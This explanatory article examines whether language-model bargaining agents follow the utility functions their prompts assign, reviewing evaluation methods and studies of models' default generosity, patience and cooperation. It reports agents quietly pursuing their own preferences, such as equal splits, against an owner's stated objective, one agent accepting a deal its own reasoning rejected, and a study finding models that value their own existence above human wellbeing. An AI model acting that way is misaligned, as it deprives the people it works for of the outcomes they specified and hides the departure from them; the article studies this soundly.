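# Do language-model agents in bargaining act on the utility functions they are given?

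## What it means for an agent to act on an assigned utility function

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to its input. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A language-model agent is a language model that a developer has connected to actions, such as placing an order or accepting an offer, and that chooses among them over several steps. Some of these agents bargain for people or firms, for example over the price of a second-hand bicycle or the terms of a deal with a supplier. The agent exchanges messages with a counterpart, which may be a person, a conventional program or another language model, until they reach a deal or the negotiation ends without one.

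An agent bargaining over a bicycle has no use for the bicycle itself, so someone has to specify what the possible outcomes are worth, usually in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it acts. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 for something but would go to $1,000 if necessary. An agent that knows only the lower figure will walk away from deals the buyer would have accepted.

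A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. An agent's assigned utility is the utility function given in its prompt. The term also covers preferences stated in words, such as "get the bike, but not above $1,000". Fidelity is the degree to which the agent's behaviour follows from its assigned utility.

We can't assume fidelity to an assigned utility function, because training may give a model preferences of its own, such as a preference for equal splits. A model's prior values are the preferences it shows when nobody has assigned it any. If an owner asks for the best price and the agent splits the difference instead, the transcript will still look sensible, so the owner may never notice.

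Economists faced a version of this problem with human subjects. To test a theory of markets in a laboratory, an experimenter has to know what the traders want, and the standard solution is to pay them. If the experimenter buys back every token for three dollars, a token is worth three dollars to whoever holds it. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out this approach as "induced value theory", on the premise that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory bear on theories of the whole economy. A language model receives no money. Only the wording of the prompt connects it to the values it is assigned, so researchers have to test whether it acts on them.

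### Two agents and two goods

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, defined a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. They have something to argue about because there are several beneficial deals, which favour different sides. If there were only one, they would simply take it.

In a simple bargaining game, agent A holds four units of good X and agent B holds four units of good Y. A's prompt assigns a value of 1 to each X and 3 to each Y, and B's prompt assigns the reverse. The agents take turns sending messages, and each may propose an exchange, make a counteroffer, or accept the current offer. Acceptance carries out the exchange and ends the game. If the messages run out first, both agents keep what they had. Erdogan and colleagues use a game of this kind with eight messages in total. They don't allow new proposals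 in the last message because the other agent would have no turn left to answer.

The utility in this example is additive: the worth of a collection of goods is the sum of the worths of its units. A fourth Y is worth as much to A as the first, and owning X makes Y neither more nor less useful. (Left and right shoes would break this rule.) If A gives x units of X and receives y units of Y, then

A's gain = 3y − x

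B's gain = 3x − y

Erdogan and colleagues state the same rule for any number of goods, multiplying the net quantity the agent receives of each good by that good's value to the agent and adding the results. Six possible outcomes illustrate most of what can happen.

| Ending | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 2 X for 2 Y | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A gives 4 X for 4 Y | 8 | 8 | 16 |
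| A gives 2 X for 4 Y | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| A gives 4 X for 2 Y | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| A gives 4 X for 1 Y | −1 | 11 | 10 |

Failing to reach a deal gives each agent a utility of zero by convention, which Nash also followed. This is the most important threshold for each agent considered alone, because either agent can always walk away. An agent's reservation value is the worst terms it should accept, since it would do better to walk away from anything worse. A's four X are worth 4 to it in total, so it needs at least 4/3 of a Y in return, which means two in whole units. When the parties are negotiating only a price, the reservation value is the most a buyer should pay or the least a seller should take. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of price negotiation, uses the established name "zone of possible agreement" for the range between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum.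 A deal inside the zone is "individually rational", meaning that it leaves neither side worse off than having no deal. If the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, there is no zone, and a good agent leaves without a deal.

The gains from trade, or surplus, are the total utility that a deal creates for all parties compared with no deal. Here they reach 16 when the agents swap everything, because every unit then goes to the agent that values it more. A deal is Pareto efficient when no other feasible deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. Swapping 2 X for 2 Y is not Pareto efficient, since the full swap raises both agents from 4 to 8. Giving 2 X for 4 Y is Pareto efficient, although the total is only 12. A already has all the Y, so B can gain more only if A hands over more X or returns some Y, and either would make A worse off. Even 4 X for 1 Y is Pareto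 efficient, although it is bad for A, because Pareto efficiency does not depend on how a deal divides the utility between the agents.

Researchers who report total gains across agents need comparable utility scales. As Nash pointed out, a utility function that represents someone's preferences is not unique, and multiplying all its numbers by a positive constant leaves the preferences the same. If B's values are multiplied by ten, so that X is worth 30 and Y 10, B's preferences have not changed, yet the largest total now comes when A hands over all four X for nothing (A loses 4, B gains 120). Such rescaling changes the totals but not which outcomes are Pareto efficient. In their two-good markets, Erdogan and colleagues make each agent's two values add up to 100, so that agents differ in the strength of their preferences and not in the size of their numbers.

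Equal division can also be inefficient, depending on what the agents divide equally. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a design for a test in which two agents divide 100 units of each of two items. One agent values the items at 2 and 1 per unit, and the other values them at 1 and 2. Halving both items gives each agent 150, for a total of 300, while giving each agent all of the item it prefers gives each 200, for a total of 400. An agent that favours equal splits loses value here only because it divides the items equally rather than the utility.

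### Dominated acceptance and the reassignment test

Suppose B offers one Y for all four of A's X, and A agrees. A has given up goods worth 4 to it and received one worth 3. This is a dominated acceptance, meaning that A accepted a deal its assigned utility function ranks below no deal. In a game played once, B's character and tactics cannot justify the decision, because A could have kept its goods.

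An agent that never does this may still be ignoring its assignment. If A always swaps everything it has for everything the other side has, it gains 8 in the example and looks like a competent trader. But if A's values are reversed, so that X is worth 3 and Y is worth 1, A gives up 12 and gets 4 in the same swap, a loss of 8. An agent that acts on its assigned values will now refuse the swap, and an A that still makes it is ignoring its assignment. The reassignment test consists of repeating a situation with different assigned values and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should.

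After the reversal, both agents value X at 3 and Y at 1, so whatever A gains B loses, and no exchange can benefit both. The right result is no deal or, at most, a trade of one X for three Y, which leaves both exactly where they were. The reversal is therefore better at detecting an agent that ignores its values than one that follows them only roughly. Raising A's value for X from 1 to 2, while leaving Y at 3, is a stricter test. The full swap still gives A a gain of 4, but giving 4 X for 2 Y changes from a gain of 2 to a loss of 2. An agent that has registered only that it prefers Y will accept that exchange in both cases.

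Researchers can also multiply all of A's values by the same positive number, which should not change how A bargains. Values of 10 and 30 express the same preferences as 1 and 3. If A bargains harder because the numbers are bigger, it is reacting to something other than those preferences.

Passing the test shows that the assigned utility function influences the agent's behaviour, but other factors may influence it too. For example, an agent might refuse the ruinous swap after the reversal but pass up a larger gain under its original values, for reasons not given in its prompt.

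### Why the outcome alone is ambiguous

With the original values, if the agents trade in whole units and B must gain something, A does best by giving 2 X for 4 Y. A then gains 10 and B gains 2. Erdogan and colleagues use the term "extraction opportunity" for a case where one agent can raise its own gain while lowering the total and still leave the other better off than before the exchange. If A never asks for this exchange and instead proposes the full swap, and B agrees, each gains 8.

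Three explanations are consistent with the same transcript of the deal. A may prefer equal gains and have given up 2 units of utility to get them. Or A may have expected B to refuse if it asked for 10. If a refusal would end the negotiation, asking for 10 is better than a certain 8 only when the probability that B accepts is above 0.8, and a cautious estimate of B's patience would put that probability lower. Or A may have considered only exchanges of equal quantities and so missed the better one.

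A theory of self-interested bargaining also predicts the even result. Nash assumed two highly rational individuals with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, each wishing to maximise its own utility. From these and a few further conditions, he derived that they should settle where the product of their gains is largest. That product is 8 × 8 = 64 for the full swap and 10 × 2 = 20 for the lopsided exchange. A and B can therefore reach an 8–8 result without either of them valuing equality, so the result alone does not show that they care about fairness.

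An agent may earn less than its assigned utility would allow for three kinds of reasons. The first is wrong valuation, where the agent misjudges what an outcome is worth to it because it multiplies incorrectly, confuses giving with receiving, or uses the value of X for Y. The second is poor bargaining, where it values outcomes correctly but negotiates badly, for instance by misreading the counterpart, conceding too early or overlooking an exchange. The third is other preferences, where it pursues something besides its assigned utility, such as equal gains, a quick agreement or the counterpart's goodwill. If an agent makes a modest offer to avoid a refusal, and B really would have refused a more demanding one, none of these explanations applies, because the modest offer was faithful to the assigned utility.

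*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's decisions along similar lines, into preferences, beliefs and reasoning, and distinguishes a model's intrinsic preferences from those that a researcher sets by prompt. The categories don't match exactly, because a false belief about B counts as poor bargaining here, while faulty reasoning can cause errors in either the valuation or the tactics. Separating the explanations also matters in practice, since a calculator would correct an agent's bad multiplication but not its preference for even splits.

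How much room an agent has to act on other preferences depends partly on how the researcher words the assignment. Erdogan and colleagues tell the trading agent that its own final utility is its "sole objective", give it the formula for its gain, and add that the counterpart's utility matters only for predicting what the counterpart will accept. They also tell it that equal gains and immediate agreement "are not objectives". Zhang and colleagues give the agent only a reservation value that it must not breach and leave the rest of its conduct open. If an agent splits the gains evenly under the longer prompt, misunderstanding of the task is an unlikely explanation. But few ordinary users would write two pages of instructions for an agent buying a bicycle, and an agent that behaves well under such a prompt may not do so under a two-line prompt.

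### Measures, and how far each one reaches

Counting dominated acceptances is the simplest check, because it requires only the assigned values and the deal. However, it is hard to infer from the count why an agent accepted a bad deal. Erdogan and colleagues report a negotiation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in which the buyer valued the item at 41.4, as its prompt specified, but accepted a price of 55. In a private field for its reasoning, the buyer had correctly calculated the loss of 13.6 and written that it should reject, so an arithmetic error does not explain the acceptance. A count of zero is also weak evidence that an agent acts on its assigned utility function, since an agent that refuses every deal never accepts a bad one.

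Offers provide more information than outcomes. A researcher can check whether A ever proposes an exchange that would leave it worse off under its assigned values, and whether it demands more Y per X after its value for X goes up. Even a rejected proposal, such as A asking for 4 Y in return for 2 X, shows that the agent considered that trade. Erdogan and colleagues use this to score the best offer either side made separately from the final deal, each as a fraction of the largest possible total. If A proposes the full swap, B counters by demanding 4 X in return for 2 Y, and A accepts, the best offer scores 1 and the deal scores 12/16, or 0.75. The agents found the most valuable exchange but lost a quarter of its value in the bargaining. Offers don't reveal preferences directly, though, because an agent may open with a high demand as a bluff or a low one to win trust.

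Studies usually report the share of gains captured as their main result. In price negotiations where a deal is possible, Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's utility by the width of the zone of possible agreement, counting a failed negotiation as zero. The average score is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in the deals that close. These are worth reporting separately, because an agent that always closes at half the surplus scores 0.5, and so does one that takes all of it but closes only half the time. The share also depends on the choice of denominator. In the full swap, A's gain of 8 is half of the total gains of 16, but 80 per cent of the 10 that A could get at most with B still gaining. And since the share depends on both sides, a low one may only mean that the counterpart bargained hard.

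Researchers can remove the counterpart's influence from the comparison by measuring the agent against an optimal player, but only if they know exactly how the counterpart behaves. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the second language model with a simulated negotiator whose rules and hidden limits they wrote, and they compute the best possible policy against it. They then run the same episode under three conditions. In the first, the agent has to infer the counterpart's hidden characteristics from prices and messages. In the second, it receives the correct probabilities for those characteristics, and in the third, it receives the characteristics themselves. If the agent does much better with the correct probabilities, its own inference was at fault. If only full disclosure helps, it was struggling with uncertainty. They use the term "control" for the gap to the optimal player that remains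 after full disclosure, which they treat as a failure to act on correct information.

That remainder is hard to interpret as evidence about fidelity. If A knows B's exact values and still does not ask for 2 X against 4 Y, it may be unable to work out the exchange, or it may prefer the equal one. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the optimal player is also optimal only against that particular simulated negotiator. It does not model how a skilled person would bargain.

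Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to pull inability and unwillingness apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

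A score of 1 means the agent used all its ability, and 0 means it did no better than a player choosing at random. The researchers estimate this ability by testing the agent separately on the component skills and calculating how well an agent with exactly those skills would do on the whole task. A score above 1 means they underestimated the agent's ability. Their tasks involve stacking blocks, but the same method can be applied to bargaining. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a random player gains 0 on average, A gains 6, and an optimal player would gain 10. Separate tests of A's arithmetic and of its guesses about B imply that it could reach 8. A scores 0.6 measured against the optimal player and 0.75 measured against its own ability, so it left a quarter of its ability unused.

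The method rests on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state. The agent has to see how the component skills fit together, otherwise a planning failure will be mistaken for a lack of motivation. It also has to try about as hard as it can on the small tests. The first assumption is harder to rely on in bargaining, because knowing when to concede is hard to test in isolation. Even when these assumptions hold, the results don't identify any competing goal, because the method measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained a model to be helpful, to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, any of which could compete with that goal.

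To distinguish between rival goals, researchers need to change the situation in ways that affect one motive but not the others. For example, taking away B's power to refuse removes A's fear of refusal. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, did this with people by comparing two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. In the dictator game, the proposed division stands, so generosity cannot come from fear of rejection. Reassigning utility functions similarly helps test for wrong valuation and habit, and researchers can combine the two methods. Suppose A sets the terms of the exchange alone, yet keeps giving B an equal gain and adjusts the quantities correctly each time its own values or B's change. A preference for equal gains would then be a good explanation of A's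 behavior, while wrong valuation and fear of refusal would be poor ones.

A researcher can also fit a utility function to an agent's choices by estimating which weights on its own gain and its counterpart's gain best reproduce them. The fitted function describes the choices compactly and often predicts new ones well. But what it implies about the agent's goals depends on how competent the researcher assumed the agent to be, and a regular mistake can show up in the fit as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. Behaviour does not uniquely determine an agent's planning method and preferences, even if researchers observe the agent in more situations or favour the simplest explanation. For example, an A that always proposes the full swap could be a skilled planner that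 likes equality or a selfish one that never considers unequal quantities, since both explanations fit every choice it makes.

The problem that theorem describes is less severe in experiments with assigned utility, because the researcher wrote the utility function and can rewrite it. The researcher only has to determine whether the assigned function explains the agent's behaviour, rather than infer from scratch what the agent wants. Changing the function and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly answers much of this question. If the function doesn't fully explain the behaviour, identifying the other influences still requires an assumption about the agent's competence or evidence from outside its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses outside evidence to study an agent that navigates a grid. It compares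 the agent's moves with optimal ones and also decodes its plans from the model's internal activity, on the grounds that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

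## What models choose when no utility function is assigned

Researchers find out a model's prior values by giving it a choice with payoffs, without telling it what to aim for. Its choice can't be unfaithful, because it has no assigned utility function to depart from. But a model that gives away half the money without being asked might keep doing so after an owner tells it to bargain hard.

### Dividing a pot of money

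Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve staff working paper. The models, which anyone can download and run, came out in 2024 or 2025. They were Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, Microsoft's Phi 4 and two variants of it with extra training in reasoning, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick.

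The main task was a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a proportion of a pot. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B rejects, A keeps everything, so a player who cares only about money offers nothing. As a check, the researchers also ran a "pie game", in which B picks whichever share it wants. Even a selfish A should then split the pot equally, and the models more or less did so.

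In the dictator game, most of the models still offered close to half, although giving now cost them money. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

To measure this generosity, Cook and colleagues fitted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 for people who dislike unequal outcomes:

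U = own payoff − α × shortfall − β × lead

The shortfall is how much less the person gets than the other player, and the lead is how much more. Whichever doesn't apply counts as zero. So α measures the person's dislike of being behind, and β their dislike of being ahead.

Suppose a person divides 100 and gives away g, which is at most 50. The person keeps 100 − g and leads by 100 − 2g, so

U = (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

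If β is below 0.5, 2β − 1 is negative, so every unit given away lowers U and the person keeps everything. If β is above 0.5, every unit given away raises U until the split is equal. Giving away more than 50 lowers U, because the person loses money and also ends up with less than the other person. With β at 0.3, keeping everything is worth 70 and an equal split is worth 50. With β at 0.6, keeping everything is worth 40 and an equal split is still worth 50. Someone who followed the formula exactly would give away 30 only if β were exactly 0.5, where every split up to half is equally good.

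Real choices are noisier than that, so the researchers added a random term. In their version, the probability of an offer is proportional to e^(U/λ), where a larger λ means more random choices. They then searched for the values of α, β and λ that made the observed offers most probable. (They use α and β the other way round and print logarithms. The table below follows Fehr and Schmidt's lettering and converts the numbers.)

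| Model | β, dislike of being ahead | α, dislike of being behind |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 3.3 |

Gemma 3 is missing from the table because its offers never varied, so there was nothing to fit. For people, Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, whose figures convert to about 0.42 and 0.49. Every model in the table except Maverick has a β far above 0.5, so these models dislike being ahead more than people do, whichever of the two figures is the human β.

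The exact estimates of β are less reliable. The formula predicts an equal split for any β above 0.5, so only the scatter of the offers distinguishes a β of 1.5 from a β of 3. For Scout, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 0.4 to 15.

The fit also counts every gift as a preference, and some of the models' explanations suggest that they misread the game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 per cent was partly that such offers are commonly accepted. Acceptance matters to the proposer in the ultimatum game, but in this game A does best if the offer is rejected. Gemma 3's explanation contained the same mistake, although Gemma 3 offered nothing. These explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers. Even so, part of the measured dislike of inequality could be wrong valuation, or an answer remembered from the research literature, which several models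 mentioned. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate such knowledge from preferences.

### The same payoffs in different words

The researchers worded the dictator game in three ways. In the first-person version, a pot must be divided "between us". In the third-person version, they describe players A and B and tell the model that it is A. In the adviser version, they ask the model to help A decide.

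Switching the description from first to third person changed many models' offers, but in different directions, so it does not reliably make a model more selfish. Mistral Small 3.1's fitted offer rose from about 16 to 44 per cent of the pot, while Maverick's fell from about 20 to 2 per cent.

The adviser version had a larger effect. Scout's fitted offer was 1 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent in both other versions, and the two Mistral Small models also dropped to 6 per cent or less. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the role the model plays. But only the adviser prompt includes a reminder that A's objective is to get as many points as possible. That reminder assigns a utility function, and it may account for much of the drop. If so, these three models largely stopped giving points away once they had an objective. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 still recommended giving away slightly more than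 half, which doesn't serve that objective. The role and the objective changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Cook and colleagues then tried three ways to steer the models towards selfish choices. The first, which they call "prompt masking", keeps the payoffs but changes the story to one about offering a discount, which is a gift just as in the dictator game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and sells at the full price if the buyer refuses. In others, a landlord considers lowering the rent, or a traveller sells leftover yen to a friend.

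Masking often worked well. Both Llama 4 models gave nothing in the trader and yen versions. OLMo 2's fitted offer fell from about half to between 6 and 22 per cent in the two rent versions, one of which asks the model to predict the landlord's offer rather than choose it. But Phi 4 still gave an acquaintance a discount of about 53 per cent on the yen, and Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the plain game, conceded about 13 per cent of the rent.

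The researchers suggest that masking works partly by steering the model away from its training text about dictator games. Masking may also work because a story about a currency trader implies that the aim is to make money. The mask may therefore give the model a new objective rather than remove a concern for fairness and reveal the model's real preferences.

The second method, personas, had much less effect. The researchers asked the models to answer as one of 60 fictional people, such as a 54-year-old secretary in Georgia with a competitive streak. Differences between personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6 per cent in the six other models compared. When playing an accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45 per cent and justified it in accounting terms. But a persona doesn't specify how much the person values each outcome, so these results are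 little evidence of how models act in explicitly selfish or generous roles.

The third method changes the model's internal activity. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity, which is called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model answered the dictator game moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. It had this effect even though the researchers had built it from prompts about the currency trader, and at extreme settings it made even Gemma 3 generous. Control vectors allow finer adjustment than masking, which took a lot of trial and error, but they require access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a closed model from its developer usually lacks.

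### Waiting for a better offer

Cook and colleagues also tested patience, which matters in bargaining because an impatient agent accepts early. In their job-search task, an unemployed worker receives a fixed benefit and a new wage offer each day. A worker who accepts an offer receives that wage every day from then on. The researchers give the model the average wage, the spread of wages and the daily chance of dying, and instruct it to maximise its lifetime income. The task therefore assigns a utility function, although the researchers use the task to infer a preference.

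A sensible worker has a reservation wage, which works like a reservation value in bargaining and is never lower than the benefit. Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear threshold. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer. Nearly all the models sometimes took a wage below the benefit, which is close to a dominated acceptance.

The researchers used each threshold to calculate a discount factor, the value of a dollar tomorrow as a fraction of a dollar today. Most averages fell between 0.2 and 0.8, which implies extreme impatience over a one-day delay. They also varied widely for the same model and story.

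Impatience is only one explanation. The only reason for a worker who maximises lifetime income to hurry is the chance of dying, so the lowest wage the worker accepts should fall as that chance rises. This threshold barely changed in seven of the eight models, and in OLMo 2 it rose. Thresholds did rise with the average wage. A rule of thumb such as "take anything clearly above average" would produce much of this pattern, and would then show up in the calculation as a preference for early income. Steering was also less dependable here. Personas had almost no effect, even on Gemma 3, and control vectors changed Phi 4's apparent patience a lot but left Gemma 3's unchanged.

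### Cooperation and incentives

A model that splits a pot equally might still respond to incentives in games where the number of points it gives up by being generous varies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, using an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of their games was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before deciding. In one version, if the first player cooperates, the second can either cooperate too, which gives both players 45 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the first player 10.

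When mutual cooperation paid 45 points and the reward for defecting was 90, GPT-4o cooperated as second player in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent of the people in an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger. The second player moves last and plays once, so fear of retaliation or a wish to build trust can't justify cooperating. When the payoff for mutual cooperation rose to 75 and the reward for defecting stayed the same, the human rate rose to 40 per cent and GPT-4o's to 100 per cent. Across the six versions, GPT-4o averaged 98 per cent and people 31 per cent. GPT-4o's rate had little room to rise from 90 per cent, but it should have started lower if the model gave much weight to its own points.

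Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function with the same α and β, plus a third term for how much the agent cares about what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They estimated β at 0.61 for GPT-4o, above the 0.5 threshold, and at 0.24 for people. They treat the estimates as a summary of behaviour and do not claim to have recovered the model's true preferences.

One of their robustness checks supports that caution. After its partner had defected, GPT-4o cooperated only 2 per cent of the time with a prompt rewritten for the model, but 95 per cent of the time with the original instructions for human participants. A dislike of inequality can't explain the higher rate, because cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own score and widens the gap in the defector's favour. GPT-4o may have failed to keep track of which situation it was in.

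Two later OpenAI models, o3-mini (January 2025) and o4-mini (April 2025), behaved very differently. As second players, they cooperated in about 1 per cent of runs after a partner had cooperated. In the researchers' ultimatum game, they almost always proposed the unequal split and always accepted one when offered. GPT-4o accepted the most unequal split only 54 per cent of the time, although accepting gave it 15 points and refusing gave it 10.

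Models' default behaviour complicates any test of assigned utility. If a researcher tells o3-mini to maximise its own points and it does, the instruction may have changed nothing. A generous assignment would be a more informative test for o3-mini, and a selfish one for GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues tried a selfish assignment with GPT-4o, describing it in its prompt as purely self-interested. Its average cooperation rate after a partner had cooperated was still 100%.

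### What reasoning changes

Developers train reasoning models such as o3-mini to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, running each game 100 times. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. In their public goods game, each of four players can keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but all four players do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

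| Model | Average share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

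The reasoning version in each pair was less generous in every game, but by widely varying amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly cooperative with extended thinking. DeepSeek V3 gave away half the pot in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so one game can be a poor guide to what a model will do in another.

The dictator results also show a limit of the Fehr-Schmidt formula, because a single β does not describe DeepSeek R1's gifts. The formula favours giving 0 or 50 points out of 100, but R1's gifts clustered around 28, with a standard deviation of about 4. A mixture of 0s and 50s would scatter far more widely.

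Models that gave less did not always accept less. Li and Shirado asked models for the lowest offer they would accept in an ultimatum game over 100 points. The average was 7 for o1 and 10 for GPT-4o, but 22 for R1 and 10 for V3. A responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer, so by this measure R1 was further from pure self-interest than V3, even though V3 was more generous.

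Two models from one developer may differ in more than reasoning, so the researchers tested GPT-4o alone and changed only how it answered. It contributed to the public good 96 per cent of the time when it chose directly, but 33 per cent of the time when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half.

Even so, it isn't clear that reasoning reveals a model's underlying preferences. In one of these runs, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest as a goal. Asking a model to think again can also suggest that its first answer was wrong. The more selfish choices did not always lead to higher earnings. In repeated games, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its own group, but groups with more copies of o1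 earned less overall.

### Training a utility function into a model

Describing GPT-4o as self-interested had not worked, so Lu and colleagues tried fine-tuning it. They generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs, calculated the best choice in each under a chosen utility function, and trained the model on the worked solutions. The "rational" agent learned from choices that maximise its own expected payoff. The "moral" agent learned from choices that give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if the other player used the same strategy.

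In a typical example for the rational agent, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, and a lone cooperator gets 34 while the defector gets 90. The worked solution assumes that a second player cooperates 28 per cent of the time after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. As second player, the agent should defect, since 90 beats 81. As first player, it should compare

Cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

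Defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

and cooperate, for purely selfish reasons.

After training, the rational agent never cooperated as second player in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the original GPT-4o almost always had. The moral agent cooperated in most versions of the game, but much less often in the one with the lowest payoff for mutual cooperation. Fine-tuning therefore changed behaviour in a way that the selfish description in the prompt had not.

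But the training did not make the agent follow the selfish utility function consistently. The rational agent always cooperated as first player, even when its own stated beliefs made that a bad choice. In the version with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, those beliefs imply about 28 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples caused this. They had selected examples to distinguish the rational agent from other types, and cooperating first was correct in many of them. The agent seems to have learned to give that common answer as well as to do the calculation.

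Behaviour in the other games was even less consistent. In the ultimatum game, the rational agent refused 15 points in every run, although refusing left it with only 10. In the trust game, where one player invests and the other can keep the proceeds or return a share, it returned a share 55 per cent of the time, although keeping everything would have earned it more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game used in training, the agent was perfectly selfish as the second player, so an owner who checked only that game would have missed this behaviour.

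### Preferences about the wider world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for models' prior values outside games. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked each question with the order reversed, to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

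From the answers they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal averages give 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability near 0 or 1.

If the answers were arbitrary, the models would often prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, a cycle that no utility function can represent. Larger models produced fewer cycles, and their answers fitted a utility function better. For the largest, below 1 per cent of the sampled triples were cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop value systems as they get larger. They also report troubling values, including cases where a model valued its own existence above human wellbeing.

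These are stated preferences, as the researchers say of their main method. Answering "A" has no consequences for the model and doesn't bring about the outcome. The consistency is evidence that the answers aren't random, but a model could also answer consistently because it has learned a coherent picture of how an AI assistant talks about such things, which may not affect how it acts. A stronger test would attach the outcomes to a task and measure whether the model works harder for the ones it ranks highly.

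The objection also applies to the games, though less strongly. The money in a dictator game with a language model is imaginary, and "I offer half" is as easy to write as "A". But being generous in the games means giving up points, and researchers can vary how many.

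## Selfish, fair and generous roles in games of dividing money

GPT-4o kept cooperating when Lu and colleagues assigned it a purely self-interested motive. Other researchers have assigned models a wider range of motives, mostly in games where one player divides money with another. These games are good tests because it is fairly clear how a player with each motive should act.

In the dictator game, the recipient has to take whatever the dictator gives. With $10 to divide, a selfish dictator should give nothing, a fair one should give $5, and one who cares only about the recipient should give all $10. A researcher can assign each of these motives to the same model in turn and check whether the gift changes.

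In the ultimatum game, the responder can veto the proposer's division and leave both players with nothing. If the responder cares only about money, a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. But people often reject low offers, and a selfish proposer has to allow for that. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a responder would accept $1 with probability 0.3, $4 with probability 0.9 and $5 for certain. The proposer's expected earnings are then

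Offer $1: 0.3 × 9 = $2.70

Offer $4: 0.9 × 6 = $5.40

Offer $5: 1 × 5 = $5.00

In the ultimatum game, a selfish player's best offer is $4, only $1 less than an equal split. A modest offer there is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than the same gift in the dictator game.

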